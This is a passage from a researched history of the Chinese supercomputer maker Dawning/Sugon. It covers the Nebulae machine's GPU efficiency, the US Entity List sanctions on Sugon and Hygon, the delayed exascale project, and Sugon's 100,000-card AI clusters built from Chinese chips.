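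Those GPUs were hard to keep busy. According to The Register (2010), each sat on a plug-in card with its own 3 gigabytes of memory. The equations in a Linpack run fill the main memory of every node, so the program has to send them to the card in pieces and fetch the results back. A commenter on mrb's post called the connection to the card a bad bottleneck for many tasks. In practice it carried perhaps 6 gigabytes a second. Each number takes up 8 bytes, so a round trip moves 16 bytes and takes about 2.7 billionths of a second. The GPU could do nearly 1,400 operations in that time, and it sits idle for part of the run unless the program has that much work for every number it sends.

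Nebulae did as well as it did because Linpack reuses its numbers many times. If its Intel processors ran at about 77% of their peak, like the processors in Dawning 5000A, its GPUs reached only about a third of theirs. The network also limited Nebulae's speed, because each node could calculate about five times as fast with a GPU as without one but still had to exchange data with the others. Tianhe-1, the other Chinese machine with GPUs in the top ten, reached a similar share of its peak, 47%. Roadrunner, an American machine with a different type of accelerator, reached 76%, so not every kind of accelerator leads to a low share.

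The low share was not a sign of waste, because GPUs supplied cheap peak speed and Nebulae did almost twice as much Linpack work per watt as Jaguar. The Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrongly calls Nebulae the first supercomputer to exceed a petaflops, or 1,000 teraflops, in measured speed. Roadrunner did so in 2008. Li Jun says only that Nebulae was the first in China, which fits the list.

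### The Loongson plans

Nebulae's speed came entirely from American chips, although Dawning's planners had twice intended to use Loongson, a Chinese general-purpose processor from ICT. They first planned to use it in Dawning 5000, but the customer, the Shanghai Supercomputer Center, wanted to run Microsoft Windows, and Loongson ran only Linux. Dawning used AMD processors instead, and the machine's TOP500 entry lists Windows as its operating system. The need to run purchased software had again determined the design, as it had when NCIC left AIX unmodified.

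In 2009 Fu still expected Dawning 6000 to use Loongson chips and to be ready in 2010. The resulting machine had two parts. One was Nebulae, which the academy's bulletin calls "a partition of Dawning 6000", and the other used Loongson processors. The Loongson part was announced in 2011 with about 3,000 eight-core chips and a speed of 300 teraflops, presumably its peak. That is a tenth of Nebulae's peak but more than Dawning 5000A's.

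The practical results of this part are much less clear. Li Jun writes that Dawning 6000 contained a large number of Loongson nodes and that they helped promote the chip, but gives no Linpack result for them and no example of work done on them. The speed Li Jun quotes for Dawning 6000 as a whole is exactly that of Nebulae. Since mrb's sum accounts for Nebulae's entire peak with Intel and Nvidia chips, Loongson contributed nothing to the world ranking. Li Jun writes that the first petaflops-level machine to use only Chinese processors was Sunway BlueLight, in late 2010.

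Loongson did better in ordinary servers, where security could matter more than speed. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that Dawning sold its first Loongson server in 2002 and was on its fourth generation by 2013, with customers in government, energy and research. ICT and the Loongson company have continued to develop the chip. The Institute of Computing Technology's *Loongson 3C6000 Server CPU* (2025) reports a peak speed of 845 gigaflops for one 16-core processor, about twice that of the whole Dawning 3000.

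### Market leader on foreign parts

The turn to clusters succeeded commercially. The academy's bulletin ranks Dawning first in China's high-performance computer market every year from 2009 to 2016. Li Jun, writing in late 2014, counts six years in which Dawning ranked ahead of IBM on China's list of its top 100 machines. Fu's figure of more than 70% is a share of Chinese-made machines only, which makes it less impressive. Sugon had 47 computers on the worldwide TOP500 list, fourth among all manufacturers, according to its own announcement, *Sugon Announces Roadmap for Exascale Computing* (HPCwire, 2016).

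Ji Fusheng, who had helped choose the parallel route, argues in Fu's article that buyers benefited from Dawning even when they chose a foreign machine. When Dawning entered an international tender, foreign companies had to revise their offers, and Ji believes that this saved users far more than the state had spent on Dawning. New competitors usually bring prices down, and the state's early spending was small. But Ji gives no bids or totals, and he was judging a policy he had helped make.

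In 2007 a Dawning 4000L helped BGP, the oil-prospecting company that had kept its American computer in the glass house, find the Nanpu field in the Bohai Bay. Fu puts the field's reserves at a billion tons and writes that by 2009 Dawning held over 70% of the market in oil exploration. Dawning 4000 machines also calculated orbits, tracked debris and worked out launch times for the crewed spacecraft Shenzhou 5 and 6. Li Jun says Dawning machines were also used for Shenzhou 7, the Chang'e 3 moon landing of 2013 and the sequencing of the rice genome. These accounts come from the company and its admirers. They don't show how much the projects depended on Dawning in particular, since another cluster of the same speed could have done the same calculations.

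In Li Jun's assessment, China's supercomputers still relied mainly on foreign processors and other key components, despite their world records. Most were underused because the centers that owned them had no stable funding to run them. Nearly all large application programs were imported, and these were expensive and came with limits on how many processors they could use. Li Jun also found too few people who understood both computing and a scientific field.

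The complaint about running costs is easy to believe. TOP500 lists Nebulae's power at 2,580 kilowatts, or about 22.6 million kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous use. At 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 18 million yuan a year, excluding staff. Li Jun also wanted to let scientists spend the equipment money in their grants on renting computer time, which suggests that the rules encouraged them to buy small machines while the big ones stood idle.

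Software was costly from the start. People's Daily (2004) reported that the Shanghai center added commercial programs worth tens of millions of yuan while it was still testing Dawning 4000A. A program licensed for 64 processors would have used 2.5% of the machine's processors. Dawning's success contributed to this dependence on commercial software, since its designers had chosen standard systems so that customers could run imported programs.

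Li Jun had reasons to stress some of these problems, since the remedies proposed in the same article (steady government funding, tax relief and lower tariffs on imported components) would all help Sugon. But Sugon advertised its machines as Chinese technology, so it gained little by admitting that the processors were foreign. The TOP500 entries for Dawning 4000A, 5000A and Nebulae confirm that those machines used foreign processors.

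China has since reached the top of the TOP500 without foreign processors, though with another builder's machine. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, more than 1,700 times Nebulae's result and about 80% of the machine's peak. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors and no GPUs. It is in the same Shenzhen center that housed Nebulae. A Linpack record doesn't resolve Li Jun's other three complaints, about how many hours a machine works for its users, whose programs it runs, and how many people know both computing and a scientific field.

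## The US Entity List designation and what Sugon has built since

In June 2019 the US government cut Sugon off from most American technology. The Macau Daily Times reported that month that the company depended heavily on Intel, Nvidia and AMD, a weakness Li Jun had described four years earlier. Sugon now builds very large AI clusters from Chinese chips. The exascale supercomputer it was developing in 2019, designed to perform a billion billion operations a second, has probably never gone into service.

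### How the Entity List works

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that may receive US-controlled goods only under license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) added Sugon, effective June 24, 2019. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

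To list an organization, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organization is acting against US national security or foreign policy, or that there is a significant risk it will. The committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law, and the department doesn't have to ask for public comment first.

If Sugon had ordered 1,000 Intel server processors from an American distributor that summer, the distributor could probably have shipped them without a license before June 24. From that day, it would have needed a license for any processors not already in transit. Officials would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse it unless the distributor gave them a strong reason to approve it. Sugon could not have avoided the rule by buying the same processors from a dealer in Shanghai, because it also covers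 resale from other countries and transfers within China.

Unlike the speed thresholds of the 1990s, which depended mainly on the computer, this rule depends on who is buying. It covers everything subject to US export regulations, so even an American power cable needs a license. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2019) advised that the rule also covered foreign products with a large share of American content and certain foreign products made directly from American technology or software.

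### Exascale computing and military customers

The committee gave two reasons for listing Sugon. The first was that Sugon was one of three organizations leading China's exascale program, along with the National University of Defense Technology and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to an army research institute. The committee also wrote that Sugon had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users" of its computers, but it quoted no statement and named no customer.

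Sugon had acknowledged defense customers in general terms. In the 2015 article on China's supercomputing industry, Li Jun listed eight fields that Dawning machines served, from aerospace to finance, and the last was defense. The article also called supercomputing a strategic technology that bears on national security. The committee referred to "a variety" of uses, which a single mention of defense does not cover, so it probably had other statements in mind as well. It may have counted Sugon's well-advertised work on the Shenzhou spacecraft, since China's armed forces run the crewed space program. The committee linked the defense university's machines to simulations of nuclear explosions, but made no such accusation against Sugon.

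Sugon said the restrictions had seriously affected its purchases of American products, according to Asia Times. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, objected to the use of state power against Chinese companies and promised to protect their rights. Gong (2019) quotes his reply in *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations*, an article for the state broadcaster CGTN, and adds that the listing would hurt AMD. None of these responses addressed the question of military customers.

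### Hygon and the AMD license

Three of the other organizations listed that day belonged to Hygon, the chip business in which Sugon is a major shareholder. Hygon made x86 server processors from a design licensed from AMD. Most commercial server software is written for x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. Hygon's chips could therefore run the purchased programs that Dawning 5000 needed to run, and that Loongson could not.

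The business consisted of a parent company in Tianjin, Hygon (spelled "Higon" in the notice), and two joint ventures with AMD in Chengdu. AMD held 51% of Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics, which had the rights to the licensed technology and arranged production. Hygon held 70% of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, which designed the chips for the Chinese market. AMD probably needed a majority stake in the company holding the technology because its x86 rights depended partly on an agreement with Intel.

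The committee found that Sugon was already acting against American interests, but that the Hygon companies only posed a significant risk of doing so, because of their ownership. There was also a practical reason to list all three, since listing Sugon alone would have let AMD keep supplying technology to Chengdu for chips that ended up in Sugon's computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security described Sugon as Hygon's majority owner, but by 2023 Sugon's stake was about 28%.

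Hygon's first processor, Dhyana, was a variant of AMD's Epyc server chip. Gong points out that it already powered the Sugon machine that ranked 43rd in the world. CDRinfo reported that PreE, a forerunner of Sugon's exascale computer, had more than 160,000 Dhyana cores.

AMD defended the arrangement in a statement that June. It said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments and other agencies starting in 2015, before it formed the joint ventures, and that none had objected. It also said the Commerce Department had confirmed that the technology was not restricted. AMD had an interest in appearing careful, but nothing in the notice contradicts its account, since the committee objected to Sugon's activities and did not accuse AMD of breaking any rule. AMD had also said that it was not licensing newer designs to Hygon.

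### Later American measures

Other US agencies followed, and the Commerce Department itself went further.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | The Pentagon puts Sugon on a list of companies with ties to the Chinese military | None directly |
| November 2020 | President Trump bars Americans from investing in companies on that list | Sugon loses access to American investors |
| April 2021 | The Commerce Department adds the supercomputing centers in Shenzhen and Zhengzhou to the Entity List | Sugon's customers need licenses too |
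| December 2021 | The Treasury adds Sugon to its own investment blacklist | Americans may not buy Sugon's shares |
| October 2022 | The Pentagon includes Sugon in a new list of Chinese military companies | Mainly a warning to business partners |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department extends its controls to more foreign-made chips for Sugon and Hygon | Factories outside the US need licenses |
| December 2022 | The Commerce Department adds ICT to the Entity List | NCIC's host institute needs licenses |

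The October 2022 rule on foreign-made chips was probably the most serious for Sugon. It applied to 28 Chinese organizations, including Sugon and the three Hygon companies. Under the rule, a factory in South Korea, for example, needs an American license to make a chip Hygon designed if the factory uses certain American equipment or software, as practically every advanced chip factory does. Asia Times, in an article apparently from 2023, cites media reports that Samsung and GlobalFoundries made Hygon's processors. Neither could lawfully continue without a license.

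### The exascale machine

Sugon had launched its exascale prototype in October 2018 and planned full machines for the national centers in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Feldman (2018), in *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype*, expected these machines to use Hygon's processors, but noted that the license covered only the first generation of AMD's Zen design, which was unlikely to be powerful enough. Feldman considered Zen 3, due in 2020, the most logical choice. He also warned that Washington might cut off such licenses, as it did eight months later, and that this would wreck China's plans for x86 supercomputers.

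The other two teams finished first. In November 2021 David Kahaner, who had reported on the 863 Program thirty years earlier, told a conference that the Sunway machine was sustaining about 1.05 exaflops and Tianhe-3 about 1.3. According to DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*, Kahaner expected a delay to Sugon's machine, which was due to deliver 2 exaflops in Shenzhen in 2022. Sugon now planned to use a new version of the Hygon processor with Hygon's DCU, a GPU-like accelerator, and Kahaner doubted it could switch soon.

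The builders of Tianhe-3 had also faced American controls, as their university had been on the Entity List since 2015. But the Tianhe and Sunway teams used Chinese processors that did not depend on AMD, while Sugon had based its machine on AMD's design. The loss of AMD's help is the most obvious cause of Sugon's delay, though technical or financial trouble may have contributed.

Asia Times quotes Jack Dongarra, a co-editor of the TOP500 list, as suggesting that all three Chinese exascale machines might already be running. The same article reports that builders started on the hall for the Shenzhen machine only in November 2022 and were due to finish in 2025. The article contains errors, such as ranking Nebulae first in the world, but the construction schedule comes from state media and is better evidence than Dongarra's guess about secret machines.

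### LineShine is not a Sugon machine

A 2-exaflops computer, LineShine, did eventually appear in Shenzhen. It took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 and kept it in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Dongarra (2026) credits the machine to the Shenzhen supercomputing center and a company called Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, "with partners", and writes that hardware development began in 2023. Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University who also directs the Shenzhen center, led the design team from the university, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

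LineShine's processor, the LX2, has 304 cores and uses the Arm instruction set instead of x86. Dongarra notes that its manufacturer is not public. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* cites an analyst who attributes the chip to Huawei, but the Shenzhen center has not confirmed this. Sugon could be among the unnamed partners, although none of these accounts mentions it. LineShine most likely took the place Shenzhen had once intended for Sugon's machine. Its success is evidence of what Chinese engineers can build under American controls, but provides little evidence about Sugon.

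The long wait did bring better energy efficiency. China's exascale program had worked with a figure of 30 gigaflops per watt, or about 33 megawatts for one exaflops, according to TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*. TOP500 lists LineShine at 52 gigaflops per watt, drawing about 42 megawatts for more than two exaflops.

### A growing company and a failed merger

Sugon's business has done better than its exascale project. Sugon's unaudited half-year results (2026) give revenue of 7.47 billion yuan, up 28% on a year earlier, and net profit of 971 million yuan, up 33%. The company has had no controlling shareholder since April 2026. Its largest shareholder, with 14.68%, is an asset company owned by ICT, the institute where Dawning began.

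In May 2025 Sugon and Hygon, the chip company Sugon had helped create, announced that they would merge. Under the plan they published that June, Hygon would have absorbed Sugon through a share exchange, and a single firm would have controlled the work from processor to finished cluster. They called off the merger in December, saying that the deal was large and involved many parties, and that market conditions had changed.

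Sugon and Hygon remain closely tied. According to a Sugon disclosure in the *China Securities Journal* (2026), Hygon supplies processors and accelerators for Sugon's servers, and Sugon's stake in Hygon had a book value of about 7 billion yuan at the end of 2025.

### From 10,000 cards to 100,000

Sugon's main AI products are now clusters of accelerator cards, which do much the same job as the GPU cards in Nebulae. Each cabinet holds 640 cards, and sixteen cabinets make a cluster of 10,240. Sugon had three of these clusters running on trial in Zhengzhou by February 2026. In April it expanded the installation to 60,000 cards, according to Sugon's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

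On July 10 Sugon inaugurated the 100,000-card Sugon 8000, also in Zhengzhou. Chinese state radio's *Inaugurato primo supercluster AI da 100mila schede interamente prodotto in Cina* (CRI, 2026) calls it the first AI cluster of that size made entirely in China. Yang Jie (2026), who visited it for the *China Securities Journal*, describes chips submerged in a clear liquid that boils and carries off their heat. Cooling and other overheads add only about 4% to the electricity the computers use. Sugon's own network links the cards with an end-to-end delay of 0.9 microseconds.

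Sugon's senior vice-president, Li Bin, told Yang that the system used six Chinese chips, all of an advanced international standard, but the article doesn't name them. The accelerators are probably Hygon's, since Soochow Securities (2026), a Chinese broker, describes Hygon DCUs as the computing core of Sugon's large AI cabinets. The factory that makes the accelerators is undisclosed. In August Sugon's board decided to withhold the names of customers and suppliers from the half-year report, partly because the company's business was sensitive.

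Li Bin was more candid about the chips in April. *863计划40年* (Lin, 2026) quotes him as saying that better tuning, cooling and software had to make up for a generation gap in chip manufacturing. This is more believable than the July statement, because a company gains little by admitting that its chips are behind.

The published speeds are hard to compare with those of other supercomputers. Sugon gives a speed of more than 5 exaflops for a cluster of 10,240 cards, or about 490 teraflops per card. TOP500 measures calculations on 64-bit numbers, but Sugon's figure is presumably a theoretical peak for shorter, less precise numbers, which are good enough for most AI work and much faster to process. LineShine's peak, for example, is 2.7 exaflops with 64-bit numbers and about 11 with 16-bit numbers, by Dongarra's figures. Reports on the launch of Sugon 8000 give no Linpack result.

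According to Lin, researchers used 45,000 cards in Zhengzhou to simulate a trillion atoms of liquid water, and 30,000 cards to simulate protein folding a thousand times faster than with traditional algorithms. That speedup reflects new software as well as new hardware. When Sugon showed the Sugon 8000's hardware at a conference in October, more than 20 applications could run on the full system, according to Wang and Ma (2026) in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*.

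Training AI models has proved harder. Li Bin told Yang in July that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards, and that using that many would hardly improve a model's performance. Chinese companies had completed training runs on about 10,000 cards.

Simulating a region of water mostly requires data from neighboring regions, as with the heated plate on Dawning 1000. During model training, the cards work on different examples and must combine their results before the next step. Suppose 10,000 cards calculate for ten seconds and take one second to combine their results. With 100,000 cards, the same calculation takes one second, but combining the results still takes at least another. The step drops from eleven seconds to at least two, so ten times as many cards make it at most five and a half times as fast. Engineers can give each card more examples per step, but beyond a certain point the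 extra examples improve the model little.

This matters less for running trained models, because separate groups of cards can handle separate requests. Li Bin estimated that Sugon 8000 could meet 5–10% of China's current demand for this work. Sugon has started on a second 100,000-card system with a Beijing institute for scientific AI.

### Did the controls make Sugon self-reliant?

Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) calls American sanctions a "catalyst for innovation". This seems partly true of Sugon. It used American processors in its fastest machines as long as it could buy them, despite two plans to use Loongson. After 2019 it had to rely on Chinese suppliers, and American limits on AI chips later gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from it. Sugon might have developed its own network and accelerators anyway, but probably not so soon.

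But other Chinese builders had already turned to domestic chips before Sugon's listing, and Sugon had invested in Hygon while AMD was still helping. The controls also hurt Sugon, which lost its place in the exascale race and has to compensate for older chip technology with more elaborate engineering. Sugon still follows American standards. It advertises that its software supports more than 99% of the basic operations in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, so that customers can keep their existing programs. NCIC had left IBM's AIX unmodified for the same reason.

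Sugon also acknowledged in its reply to the stock exchange that some of its storage products still used foreign chips, and that it planned to replace switch chips from the American company Broadcom. It has set aside 2 billion yuan from a bond issue for a new generation of Chinese storage systems and expects to finish the project in July 2029.
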